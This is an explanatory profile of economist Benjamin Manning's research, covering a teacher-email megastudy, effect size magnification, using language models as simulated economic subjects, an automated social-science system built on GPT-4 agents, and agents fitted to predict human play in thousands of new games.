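# Benjamin S. Manning: research on AI agents and economics at MIT Sloan

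## From mathematics and field experiments to simulated subjects, 2013 to 2023

Benjamin S. Manning is an economist and a doctoral candidate in the Information Technology group at the MIT Sloan School of Management. He studies language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in two roles: as stand-ins for the people who answer surveys and take part in experiments, and as agents that make decisions for people in markets. (Two other people are easy to mistake for him: an engineer and educator also named Benjamin Manning, and Sam Manning of GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance.)

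Economists read the work because studies with people are slow and expensive, so many ideas about behaviour are never tested. A program that could predict even roughly how people would respond would let researchers try many designs first and spend their money on the promising ones. In a December 2025 MIT News profile, *Exploring how AI will shape the future of work*, Manning describes a future in which researchers run millions of simulations in minutes before paying for a human study.

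### Education and early jobs

Manning earned a degree in mathematics at Washington University in St. Louis, where he studied from 2013 to 2017. His online CV lists a 2016 internship at Optiver, a trading firm, followed by a year teaching mathematics at Phetpittayakom School, a high school in Thailand. He then held several research assistantships, the first at Dartmouth College in 2018 and 2019 with Sydney Finkelstein, who studies management. From 2019 to 2021 he did a master's in public policy at Harvard, and from 2020 he also worked for the political scientist Jon Rogowski at the University of Chicago. He joined the psychologist Angela Duckworth at the University of Pennsylvania in 2021 and began his doctorate at MIT in 2022. John Horton, an economist known for experiments in online labour markets, chairs his committee.

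The Pennsylvania job lasted about a year. According to MIT IDE's short biography, *Benjamin Manning*, he worked there on large randomised trials and studied bias in researchers' own decisions. Each line of work led to one paper.

### The teacher emails

In the autumn of 2021, Zearn Math, a nonprofit whose online lessons pupils use in class, set out to email 140,461 elementary school teachers once a week for four weeks. The emails were part of a megastudy, a large field experiment that tests many ideas at once on the same population with the same measure of success. Duckworth, Ko and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *A national megastudy shows that email nudges to elementary school teachers boost...* According to the paper's credits, Manning helped design the research, while others carried it out, analysed the data and wrote the paper.

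Nineteen behavioural scientists and two educators wrote fifteen email campaigns. One asked teachers to plan the week with a printable calendar, another asked them to consider the platform from their pupils' point of view, and a third offered classroom posters with celebrity selfies. The researchers randomly assigned about 7,400 teachers to each campaign and 29,513 to a control group, whose emails said only that reading messages from Zearn earned raffle tickets. They counted the lessons pupils completed.

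Pupils in the control group finished an average of 1.78 lessons in the four weeks. Pupils whose teachers were in any of the fifteen campaigns finished 1.81, a gain of 1.89%. In the best campaign, teachers were told to log in each week and see how their class was doing, and their pupils finished 5.06% more lessons than the control group. The best of fifteen noisy results is probably partly luck, and correcting for that lowered the estimate to 3.30%. No other campaign had a statistically significant effect after Duckworth and colleagues adjusted for making fifteen comparisons. Emails that referred to data on the teacher's own class did better than the rest by 2.26%. The small gains persisted over the next eight weeks.

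Delivery problems may partly explain why the effect was so small. Zearn sent the wrong email, or none, to nearly 12% of the teachers. The analysis correctly kept those teachers in their randomly assigned groups to protect the comparison, but this makes the estimated effect smaller. Teachers also opened only about a quarter of the emails. It is also unclear how the winning campaign worked, because it asked teachers to log in, yet the study found no significant rise in how often they did. The 1.89% figure comes from an analysis outside the preregistered plan, which the team filed publicly before it collected the data.

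Before anyone outside the analysis had seen the results, the team asked 15 of the scientists who had helped to design the campaigns, 29 Zearn staff and 100 teachers how many extra lessons the emails would produce. The true answer was 0.03. The scientists' average guess was 1.07, the teachers' was 2.90 and the staff's was 3.87. A few very high guesses pulled up the scientists' average, but their median of 0.41 was still more than ten times too high. The three groups largely agreed about which campaigns would do best, but their ranking bore little relation to the real one. The scientists and the staff did correctly expect emails with class data to do better than the others.

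In *Effect Size Magnification*, Gandhi, Manning and Duckworth (2024) propose that informed people overestimate effects so much because of limited attention. While a researcher thinks about one variable, they lose sight of the others, and its effect seems larger than it is. Psychologists state their findings in the form "x relates to y", which suggests a strong relation. But many causes shape anything a person does, so any one of them usually contributes little. Researchers know this and still run studies with too few participants to detect small effects.

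*Effect Size Magnification* likens this to the fovea, the part of the eye that sees most sharply, because a narrow focus distorts but also lets a researcher see one relation clearly. Its authors therefore do not expect an easy cure. They advise researchers to expect smaller effects, look for the conditions under which an effect grows or vanishes, and occasionally consider the variables they do not study. The email forecasts fit this idea quite well. Teachers know best what else fills a school day, yet they overestimated the effect by more than the scientists did. That looks more like neglect of those other factors than ignorance of them, though some teachers may simply have had no sense of how many lessons a class completes on Zearn.

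### From field experiments to language models

The record of Manning's turn to language models consists mostly of dates. He arrived at MIT in 2022, and in 2023 he spoke at an Oxford workshop on AI called Talking to Machines and at the MIT FutureTech group's seminar. In MIT News, he says the first year of his doctorate taught him more than four years of college and gave him the tools for research in economics and AI, "something I never imagined I'd be capable of." By July 2024, when the behavioural science podcast Behavioral Grooves devoted its episode *Unmasking AI* (2024) to him, he was writing a thesis on the subject. The episode's notes link to one paper, on what its title calls *Homo silicus*.

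Horton wrote the first version of that paper alone, in January 2023, so the idea was his. Apostolos Filippas and Manning are co-authors of the current version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023). The earliest dated entry for the joint version on Manning's curriculum vitae is an extended abstract at a 2024 conference on economics and computation, so he and Filippas probably joined between early 2023 and the middle of 2024. The account below follows their much-revised joint text of February 2026.

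A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers also tune the model, partly with ratings from human judges, so that it follows instructions. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of words is. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher values its answers vary from run to run.

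A prompt is the written instructions a user gives the model, which can include a description of who the model should act as. A model with a role and a task is an AI agent. An agent that answers a survey or takes part in an experiment in place of a human participant is a simulated subject. It carries over no information from one question to the next unless the researcher supplies it, so a researcher can put every version of a question to the same agent, whereas a person would soon notice what the experimenter was changing.

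### The *Homo silicus* argument

*Homo economicus* is the rational agent of economics textbooks. Economists give it a budget, information and preferences, and work out how it would behave. Horton and colleagues propose giving a language model the same things in a prompt and observing what it does. They call a model used this way *Homo silicus*.

A language model's answers may resemble ours because its training text records human behaviour in two ways. The text includes a great deal of social science, which describes behaviour explicitly through theories and findings. It also includes everything else that people write, such as news, reviews, arguments and advice, in which they show how they choose without meaning to state a law about it. The paper's example is a line from Proverbs about a buyer who runs down the goods and then goes off to boast of the purchase. A reader can learn from that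 verse that buyers are not always frank, without needing a theory of strategic communication.

The training method matters as well. During training, the model receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Matching the real frequencies keeps that penalty low over many texts, so a model can return more than the average of what it has read, contrary to a common objection. A model that had read millions of reports of random numbers between 0 and 1 would produce numbers from across the whole range instead of repeatedly answering 0.5. A simulated population can therefore, in principle, vary as a real one does, which is what an economist wants from it.

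A harder objection is that the models learn from what people say, while economists have long preferred to watch what people do. Horton and colleagues answer that public text contains plenty of candid reasoning and many records of actual choices. One author's parent, who runs a construction company, reads the other side's notes upside down during negotiations because people write down the price they would really accept. That habit is now described in a public paper that models can learn from. The reply is fair, but it does not establish how much of the text is candid. The authors concede that what people choose to post and what developers choose to keep both skew the record, and they say that simulations are not unequivocal evidence about human behaviour.

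So they compare simulation to economic theory more than to data. A theorist puzzled that large firms pay more than small ones builds a model, finds that it predicts no gap, adds a mechanism and tries again. Nobody takes the result as proof about real firms. It suggests where to look. A simulation can play the same part, and it bends more easily. Take the equation that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin used in 2002 to describe a person, B, who chooses how to split money with another, A:

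U_B = (ρr + σs) · π_A + (1 − ρr − σs) · π_B

Here π_A and π_B are the two payoffs. The variable r equals 1 when B gets at least as much as A, and s equals 1 when B gets no more than A; otherwise each is 0. Charness and Rabin estimated ρ and σ, the weights B puts on A's money when ahead and when behind, from human choices. The equation works well for two people but doesn't cover a third. If half the players are friends, a researcher must add a variable and estimate everything again. With a language model, the researcher makes either change by adding a sentence to the prompt.

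A drawback is that no one can yet read a language model and see what it assumes, as anyone can with the equation. The proposed remedy is to write the theory into the prompt in plain words ("You only care about fairness between players") and to check in simple cases that the agent obeys. This helps with the behaviour the instruction covers. In new situations that the instruction doesn't cover, the model relies on its training, and those are the situations a researcher most wants to simulate.

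Horton and colleagues cite the teacher emails, along with other work, as evidence that trained social scientists are bad at forecasting the results of experiments, so a simulation may only need to improve on human judgement to be informative. That is a low standard, because a simulation that overstated the effect of the emails tenfold would have been more accurate than the scientists' average guess and would still have misled Zearn.

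### The snow-shovel experiment

In 1986 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people about a hardware store that sells snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. 82% of respondents called the increase unfair.

Horton and colleagues put the question to AI agents. They tested four new prices and told each agent that it held one of six political views, from socialist to libertarian. They collected 100 answers for each combination, 2,400 in total. The agents rated the price rise from 1 (very unfair) through 2 (unfair) and 3 (acceptable) to 4 (completely fair). A researcher can keep rewriting a prompt until it produces the desired answers and then report only the last version, so they also reran the whole experiment three times: with the question translated into ten languages, with reworded stories, and with adversarial stories meant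 to break the pattern. The table gives the average rating for each political view, as their regressions estimate it before subtracting the effect of the size of the price rise.

| Political view in the prompt | Original story | Translated | Reworded | Adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Socialist | 1.42 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Leftist | 1.48 | 1.82 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| Liberal | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.28 | 1.92 |
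| Moderate | 2.86 | 2.35 | 2.73 | 2.58 |
| Conservative | 3.17 | 2.36 | 3.16 | 3.10 |
| Libertarian | 3.72 | 3.20 | 3.96 | 3.78 |

Agents further to the right found the price rise fairer, and this pattern did not reverse in the reworded or adversarial stories. Larger rises seemed less fair in every version, but the effect was small. In the original story, each extra dollar lowered the rating by about 0.006 points, so a $5 rise lowered it by 0.03, compared with 1.44 for changing "moderate" to "socialist". Political view alone accounted for 80% of the variation in the answers and price alone for 4%.

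The simulated answers match people's less closely than the tidy ordering suggests. The fitted line, a crude summary of four prices, puts a moderate agent's rating of the original $5 rise at 2.83, just short of "acceptable", although most people in 1986 called that rise unfair. The 82% figure covers all respondents together, so it offers no check on the political ordering, which is the strongest pattern in the simulation. The experiment reproduces the direction of people's judgments and adds a prediction about politics that someone would have to test on people.

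Translation weakened the results the most. The gap between the ends of the scale narrowed, liberals were slightly more tolerant of the price rise than conservatives, and price and politics together explained 46% of the variation, down from 85%. Horton and colleagues suggest that "liberal" and "conservative" mean different things outside English-speaking countries. That explanation is plausible, and it would be a problem for anyone trying to build a population of simulated subjects from one-word labels.

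The paper's other four experiments had equally mixed results. In Charness and Rabin's money-splitting games, baseline agents (models with no instructions beyond the task) chose quite differently from people. A mixture of fair-minded, selfish and efficiency-minded agents, with weights fitted to the human choices, about halved the prediction error in a second set of games. Five models asked to divide a road-safety budget all leaned towards whichever division the question presented as the existing one, as William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser's human subjects had in 1988. Ryan Oprea had found in 2024 that people misjudge sure payoffs in the same lopsided way as lotteries if the arithmetic is hard enough. The agents did so too, and among the more capable models the effect was clearest when the prompt called them "very bad at math". In the last experiment, 43 models playing an employer hiring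 a dishwasher chose more experienced workers under a $15 minimum wage, which agrees with Horton's own field experiment. The shift was about three months of experience when the prompt mentioned a typical wage for the job, but about one month when it didn't.

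## Automating the social science experiment, 2024

In the *Homo silicus* experiments, a person still had to think of the question, write the prompts and plan the analysis. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), Manning, Zhu and Horton gave those jobs to a language model too. Their program takes a one-line description of a social situation, proposes a hypothesis about it, creates AI agents, has them talk to each other and analyzes the results. A researcher can change any decision along the way, but the program can also run without help. Manning and Kehang Zhu, who was then at Harvard, contributed equally.

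### Structural causal models

A buyer's budget and a seller's attachment to a mug might affect whether the two reach a deal. This hypothesis could mean that each factor matters separately, that a seller who notices that the buyer is rich becomes more attached to the mug, or that a buyer who notices the seller's attachment decides to spend more. A person running an experiment can settle which version to test as they go, but a program needs it specified.

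A structural causal model is a diagram with equations stating which variables cause which outcomes. For the first reading of the mug hypothesis, the equation is:

Deal = β₁ · Budget + β₂ · Attachment + ε

Here β₁ is the change in the probability of a deal for each extra dollar of budget, β₂ is the change for each step up in attachment, and ε covers everything else.

The equation determines most of the experiment. The program must create buyers with different budgets and sellers with different degrees of attachment, because these are the variables on the right side. It measures the variable on the left by asking a question after the conversation ends. The equation also fixes the analysis before any data exist, since an ordinary regression estimates β₁ and β₂. The language model therefore makes only a few early choices. Manning and colleagues argue that if it had to invent the design and analysis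 freely each time, there would be too many possible choices for automation to be feasible.

The program always assumes a linear equation, in which each cause adds a fixed amount to the outcome regardless of the other causes. This limitation matters in the auction below.

### From a scenario to a data set

The user types a scenario such as "two people bargaining over a mug". The program inserts it into a series of more than 50 prewritten prompts and sends them to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-4 first lists the people involved, then an outcome, then some possible causes, and generates a way to measure each one. It also rewrites each cause as a description an agent can read about itself ("your budget for the mug") and lists values for it. Another prompt has GPT-4 check that the values make sense together. If every buyer had less money than every seller would accept, the agents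 might never trade and the runs would be wasted.

Each agent receives a name, a role, a goal, a constraint and its own value for each cause. A seller might aim for the highest possible price and refuse anything below a set minimum. The buyer doesn't know that minimum unless the seller reveals it. Agents have no age, personality or background unless the hypothesis requires one, so they don't represent any particular population.

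Language models write in turns, so a conversation between them needs a rule for who speaks next. GPT-4 chooses the rule from a menu of six. For example, two bargaining agents alternate, while in a courtroom the judge speaks after each of the other agents. Two of the rules use a coordinator, an extra copy of the model, hidden from the agents, that reads the transcript and chooses the next speaker or the next reply. Under all six rules, the coordinator decides after each statement whether the conversation should continue, and the program stops it after 20 statements at most.

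The program runs the conversations in parallel, normally one for each combination of values. It then asks an agent or the coordinator the outcome question, converts the answer to a number and passes the data to a standard statistics package. The team had not automated the next step, a follow-up experiment that drops the causes that made no difference and tries new ones. The paper's four experiments, 1,073 conversations in total, took about five hours and cost a little over $1,000.

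### The four experiments

GPT-4 chose the outcome and the causes for the mug sale and the bail hearing, while the researchers chose them for the job interview and the auction and left the remaining steps to the program.

In the mug sale, the program ran 405 negotiations, covering nine budgets, nine minimum prices and five levels of attachment, and half of them ended in a deal. Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by 3.7 percentage points, while each extra dollar on the seller's minimum lowered it by 3.5 points and each step up in attachment lowered it by 2.5. The buyer could afford the seller's minimum in 45 of the 81 pairings of budget and price (56%), so agents who followed their instructions and usually closed a feasible sale would produce roughly the same deal rate and the same effects of budget and minimum price. The effect of attachment is more interesting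 because nothing in the instructions forced it, but it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044, meaning chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 4% of the time).

Manning and colleagues also used the mug data to show why a program should choose which causes to study before it collects any data. They measured the length of each conversation and found that the buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price both affected it. Then they pretended not to know how the data had been generated and added "whether a deal occurred" as another cause of length. The estimated effects of the budget and minimum price shrank towards zero and were no longer statistically significant. Whether a deal occurs depends on those two prices, so holding it constant hides part of their effect. A researcher searching for causes in the logs of an open-ended simulation, such as one where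 agents wander about a virtual town, could easily make the same mistake.

**The bail hearing.** A judge set bail for a defendant accused of $50,000 of tax fraud, in 245 hearings with a prosecutor and a defence attorney. Bail averaged $54,429. Each previous conviction added about $522 (p = 0.012), and the number of cases the judge had already heard that day made no clear difference. Each step up in the defendant's remorse was associated with $1,153 less bail, but this fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). In the introduction to the March 2024 draft, the researchers write that remorseful defendants received lower bail, but in the results section they call the effect unclear, which is the better reading. The result on convictions is also somewhat fragile, because it was no longer significant by itself when the researchers let the causes modify one another, though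 that version of the model estimates more effects from the same 245 hearings.

AI agents simulated 80 interviews between an employer and applicants for a job as a lawyer. Passing the bar exam raised an applicant's chance of an offer by 75 percentage points, while the applicant's height and the number of friendly phrases the interviewer used had no detectable effect. Employers made offers in 62% of the interviews, and half of the applicants had passed the bar, so employers must have made offers to nearly all of those who had passed and about a quarter of those who hadn't.

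In the auction, three bidders competed for a piece of art, with bids rising from $50. Each bidder had a private budget of between $50 and $350, in steps of $50, which makes 343 possible combinations. Auction theory predicts that the price will equal the second-highest budget, because bidding stops when the second-last bidder drops out. The simulated prices were usually within about $11 of that prediction.

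The fitted equation did much worse. In it, each extra dollar in a bidder's budget raises the price by 35, 29 or 31 cents, depending on the bidder. Those figures are near a third because each bidder has about a one-in-three chance of holding the budget that sets the price. They are sensible averages, but they can mislead about a particular auction. If two bidders have $100 each and the third bidder's budget rises from $100 to $350, the second-highest budget is still $100, so the theoretical price doesn't change, but the equation adds about $78. If one of the other two bidders has $350 instead, the same increase in the third budget raises the theoretical price by $250, while the equation still adds about $78.

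The equation lacks the second-highest budget as a variable. When the researchers added this variable, it explained about 98% of the variation in price. They say the program could have found it given enough attempts, but it did not, and the researchers already knew the theory when they supplied it.

Eighty of the 343 auctions reached the limit of 20 statements before anyone had won, and the researchers removed them from the data. The second-highest budget averages $200 across all 343 combinations, by symmetry, but $181 in the data behind the fitted equation, which implies an average of about $262 in the missing auctions. The limit mostly cut off auctions with high budgets, where bids had further to rise. The close match with theory therefore comes from auctions that ended fairly early, and the remaining data are no longer the balanced experiment that the program designed.

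The team admits that none of the findings is surprising. The more serious limit is that no human took part in any of the four experiments. The mug sale, the hearing and the interview have no outside check. The auction results can be checked against auction theory and earlier evidence from real auctions, although agents who have been told their maximum budget will match the theory just by following their instructions.

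### Could the researchers have just asked?

Since GPT-4 supplies both the hypothesis and the subjects, a researcher might be able to skip the conversations and simply ask it what would happen. Manning and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 a full description of each experiment, including the equation, the values and the number of runs, and asking it to predict all twelve effects. "Points" in the table are percentage points on the chance of a deal or a job offer.

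| Experiment | Cause | Effect in the simulation | GPT-4's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mug sale | Buyer's budget, per dollar | +3.7 points | +5 points |
| Mug sale | Seller's minimum, per dollar | −3.5 points | −7 points |
| Mug sale | Seller's attachment, per step | −2.5 points | +2 points |
| Bail hearing | Each previous conviction | +$522 | +$5,000 |
| Bail hearing | Each case already heard that day | −$75 | −$200 |
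| Bail hearing | Defendant's remorse, per step | −$1,153 | −$3,000 |
| Job interview | Passing the bar exam | +75 points | +60 points |
| Job interview | Each friendly phrase | −0.2 points | +20 points |
| Job interview | Applicant's height, per centimetre | +0.3 points | +10 points |
| Auction | First bidder's budget, per dollar | +$0.35 | +$0.50 |
| Auction | Second bidder's budget, per dollar | +$0.29 | +$0.50 |
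| Auction | Third bidder's budget, per dollar | +$0.31 | +$0.50 |

GPT-4 correctly predicted the direction of ten of the twelve simulated effects, but its predictions averaged 13.2 times the size of those effects, or 5.3 times without the worst case. The behavioural scientists made the same kind of error about the teacher emails. The paper presents GPT-4's errors as evidence that simulation reveals something a direct question does not.

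The averages exaggerate GPT-4's typical error. Its median overstatement was a little under twofold. The two largest misses, on friendliness and height, involve effects that the experiment could not distinguish from zero, and dividing by a number close to zero produces a huge ratio whatever the prediction. Those two predictions are also impossible as stated. The applicants' heights ranged over 35 centimetres, so 10 points per centimetre would change the chance of a job by 350 points. GPT-4 seems to have confused the units. It was also less reliable at predicting the direction of effects than its score of ten out of twelve suggests. When the researchers asked 100 times at a higher temperature and averaged the answers, it got only eight right.

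The auction provides a cleaner test. The researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the final price directly for each combination of budgets and measured its accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared misses. GPT-4's error was 8,628, which corresponds to a typical miss of $93, while auction theory's was 128. Predicting the average price of $187 every time would have given an error of about 3,900, less than half of GPT-4's.

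The researchers then showed GPT-4 the equation fitted to all the other auctions and asked again. Its error fell to 1,505, a typical miss of $39. This improvement, which the paper emphasizes, came mostly from the equation. Plugging the budgets directly into the equation gives an error of 725, less than half of GPT-4's.

Manning and colleagues sum up their result by saying that "the LLM knows more than it can (immediately) tell." That seems right for GPT-4 and these auctions, because agents bidding against each other reached prices that the same model could not predict when asked. But the bidders were copies of GPT-4, so the test does not show that simulations predict people's behaviour better than direct questions do. The team also tested only one model, which OpenAI released in 2023. Later models are much better at reasoning through problems like the auction, so the gap between asking and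 simulating may well be smaller for them.

### Reception

The paper spread quickly among people who follow AI and economics. Zhu's list of *Works* links to coverage in the blog Marginal Revolution and two newsletters, One Useful Thing and The Future of Being Human. Manning submitted the work as his MIT master's thesis in September 2024.

In July 2026, the paper's status at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, was "reject and resubmit". This means the editors turned the paper down but are willing to consider a substantially new version, which is less encouraging than an ordinary request for revisions. That same month, the paper appeared in the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC 2026) in Rome. The abstract of this version, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2026), is identical to that of the 2024 working paper, with the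 same four scenarios and no mention of human data. The wording had changed more between the March 2024 draft and the working paper, when the subtitle went from "A Structural Causal Model-Based Approach" to "Language Models as Scientist and Subjects", a more ambitious description.

The psychologist M. J. Crockett's *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026) cites the paper as a proposal to automate all of research, with language models replacing both the subjects and the scientists. This is partly unfair, because the March draft states that its point is not to replace human subjects and that the system "could just be a tool for piloting". But the paper's conclusion also describes a "more expansive and exciting view", in which simulated findings sometimes hold in the real world, and Crockett's concerns apply to that view.

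One of those concerns is that companies keep their models' training data secret and alter the models without warning, so nobody can build reproducible science on them. Manning and colleagues count reproducibility among the system's strengths because it saves every decision and transcript in a file that others can rerun. The file preserves the experiment's design exactly, but if the model has changed, a rerun uses different subjects. Crockett also warns that researchers will mistake the questions a tool can handle for all the questions worth asking. The program can only study causes that fit in a line of a prompt and outcomes an agent can report afterwards, which excludes much of social life.

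The lack of human data also raises the more technical problem of how to validate a model's answers. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, describes a common pattern in which researchers show that a model reproduces some human results and then argue that it can approximate people more broadly. Trusting the bail hearing because the auction came out right would follow that pattern. A related paper, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), examines when researchers can treat a model's answers as interchangeable with people's and when they must first adjust them statistically, which requires some answers from people. Zhu and Horton have since worked with others to compare language models' bids with human experimental data, the kind of evidence the auction needed.

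### Later systems

Some newer systems keep a person in charge of the research. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentEconomist*, built one that starts from an economist's rough idea, searches more than 13,000 papers for related work and turns the idea into an experiment in a simulated economy of households, firms, a government and a bank. Like Manning and colleagues' program, it requires a hypothesis to name things the simulation can vary and measure. If a hypothesis can't be put in that form, the system must report why and suggest a substitute. The researcher sets the goal and interprets the result. Human experts and language models rated the system's ideas as more novel and better grounded in the literature than those of general-purpose models. These ratings don't show whether the simulated households behave like real ones.

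Another approach automates the analysis of real data, which avoids the question of whether simulated people resemble real ones. *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) lists several recent efforts of this kind in economics. Zhang (2026), a sociologist who studies AI agents as research assistants, finds them fast, broad and good at setting up methods, but weak on original theory and on the unwritten knowledge of a field. The 2024 experiments fit that description fairly well. GPT-4 produced sensible variables and a workable design for the mug sale within minutes, but most people would have guessed the hypotheses.

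Manning and colleagues suggested that a future program could run continuously, using the results of each simulation to choose the next. *AI All The Way Down* describes the danger of this idea as an infinite regress, in which AI-centred research accumulates with nothing to ground it and its practical value remains unknown. Such a program would have discarded the judge's caseload as a cause after one round of simulated bail hearings and moved on to others. If real judges do change their decisions over a long day, the later rounds would not have returned to the question.

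## Predicting how people play new games, 2025 to 2026

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) compared AI agents with real people, which the 2024 experiments had not done. Manning and Horton built the agents from a small set of data on human play and used them to predict how people would play games that were almost certainly new to everyone. They then paid thousands of people to play those games. The first version of the paper appeared in August 2025 and the revision in March 2026.

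Economists have received this paper better than the automated experiments. Manning's résumé lists a best paper award from the 2025 Workshop on Information Systems and Economics and a "revise and resubmit", the ordinary request for revisions, at *Econometrica*, another of the most selective journals in economics. Marginal Revolution called the paper "pathbreaking", though Tyler Cowen, one of the blog's two authors, had helped to fund it. (Both authors of the paper also have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software ran the simulations.)

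### Why a good fit can mislead

With enough attempts, a researcher can nearly always find a prompt that makes a model's answers match a given set of human answers. Manning and Horton illustrate this with invented data from a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give another. In their example, people with $20 offer between $6 and $9. An agent told to pick random numbers between 6 and 9 matches them well, and so might an agent told "You are self-interested but fair." When people have only $5, they offer $1 or $2. The number-picking agent then offers more than it has, while the fair-minded agent can still give a little less than half.

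Statisticians usually guard against this by fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. That doesn't help here, because random numbers between 6 and 9 would match any part of the $20 data. Manning and Horton therefore test their agents on a different game. (The snow-shovel reruns changed the wording of a question, but compared the simulations only with one another.)

Their method starts with a theory that plausibly applies to both the games with human data and the new ones. The researcher writes theory-grounded prompts, which describe behaviour in the terms of that theory, and has the model play a known game under each prompt. The next step is to find the mixture of prompts whose combined answers come closest to the human answers:

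minimise d(P, Σ w_θ · P̂_θ), where every w_θ ≥ 0 and Σ w_θ = 1

Here P is the distribution of human answers, P̂_θ is the distribution the model produces under prompt θ, and d measures the distance between distributions. The weight w_θ is the share of the simulated population that receives prompt θ. The researcher then freezes the weights and has the agents play a different game for which human data exist. If the agents predict those data better than baseline agents do, the researcher uses them on a game with no human data. Manning and Horton concede that this last step is still a leap, as it is when an economist applies any theory to a new case.

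### The 11–20 game

Their main example is a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

Arad and Rubinstein designed the game to measure level-k reasoning, a theory in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think about other players. A level-0 player takes the safe 20. A level-1 player expects that and asks for 19, which would win the bonus. A level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game's equilibrium, players pick at random from 15 to 20, choosing 15 or 16 half the time. Only 7% of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students asked for 15 or 16, while 62% asked for 17 or 18.

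The baseline agents did not resemble the students either. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, played the game 1,000 times with no further instructions and asked for 19 in 87% of plays. Manning and Horton measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which shows how badly one probability distribution predicts another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log[P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the share of people who choose x, and Q(x) is the probability the model gives it. A perfect match scores zero, and the score rises steeply when many people choose an option the model gives a very low probability. For example, 32% of the students asked for 17. A model that gave 17 a probability of 1% would add 0.32 × log 32, or about 1.1, to its score. The baseline agents scored 2.7 in total.

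Manning and Horton then wrote ten candidate prompts, most of them describing a person who varies between certain levels of reasoning. The best mixture gave 47% of the weight to an agent that varies between levels 1 and 3 and 34% to one that varies between levels 0 and 5. Another 11% went to an agent that picks lower numbers at random, and the prompt "You are Homo Economicus" received none. This mixture had a KL divergence of 0.3.

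Two variants that Arad and Rubinstein had also run provided a harder test. In the "costless" version, every request below 20 pays the same 17 shekels, so a player loses nothing more by undercutting further. In the "cycle" version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. Students requested higher numbers in both, most often 19. With its weights unchanged, the mixture scored 0.15 on the costless version and 0.28 on the cycle version, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for the baseline.

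Manning and Horton repeated the fitting with prompts unrelated to strategic reasoning. Given twenty historical figures, the procedure put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar and the rest on Confucius, and the KL divergence on the original game was still 2.16. Given the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, it put all the weight on one type, and the divergence was 2.36. Ten agents, each told always to pick one particular number, necessarily fitted the original data perfectly. All three sets did worse than the baseline on both variants. On those variants, the fixed-number agents repeated the original pattern exactly, although the students had changed theirs.

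### From four new games to 1,500

GPT-4o's training data may well have included accounts of Arad and Rubinstein's experiments, so Manning and Horton wrote four new games. Three offered choices from 1 to 10 and paid points, and the fourth offered choices from 1 to 7. After the agents played, 955 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, played the same games. The mixture's KL divergence was between 53% and 73% lower than the baseline's. In two of the games, the agents predicted the new participants' choices better than the 2012 students' choices did. This makes the result more useful than a copy of old data, although the students and the Prolific workers were quite different groups.

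The researchers had picked those four games themselves, and all four closely resembled the original. For a broader test, they defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the points for each choice, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. In one game, players choose a number from 5 to 14, receive that number of points minus two, and each get 10 more if their numbers differ by 6. Some games reward cooperation, and in others only one player can win the bonus.

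Level-k theory alone can't make predictions for such a varied family of games, because someone must first decide what a level-0 player would do in each one. Taking the highest number is no longer the obvious choice if, for example, both players win a large bonus by picking the lowest. The prompts loosely describe level 0 as taking the most guaranteed money, and GPT-4o then infers what each level means under the new rules. Manning and Horton call the agents "general" because the agents can apply one theory to any game that a researcher can describe in words.

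The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and assigned 4,500 Prolific workers to them, about three per game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. The researchers used the same mixture of agents as before, with weights fitted to 108 students, and recorded the agents' answers before any of these people played.

The comparison included two theories besides the baseline agents. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, level-0 players choose at random and every other player responds to a mixture of all the levels below. Manning and Horton set the average level at 1.5, the value earlier experiments supported. The preregistered plan did not include this model; they added it after readers suggested it. The other theory was Nash equilibrium, with a standard procedure for choosing one equilibrium when a game has several.

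For each person, they took the logarithm of the probability that the agents gave to the person's actual choice and subtracted the logarithm of the rival's probability for the same choice. They averaged these differences within each game and then across games, and converted the result back into a ratio. An equilibrium that allows only one number gives every other number a probability of zero, so a single person choosing another number would give it the worst possible score. They therefore mixed 20% random choice into every prediction except the cognitive hierarchy model's, which already contains about that much.

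| Model | Probability the agents gave people's choices, relative to this model | Games in which the agents did better | People who chose this model's likeliest number | People who chose one of its likeliest three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level-k agents | – | – | 24.3% | 52.9% |
| Baseline agents | 1.54 times | 71.5% | 16.8% | 39.1% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.48 times | 64.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |
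| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 times | 62.2% | 30.4% | 49.6% |
| All numbers equally likely | 1.22 times | 64.3% | – | – |

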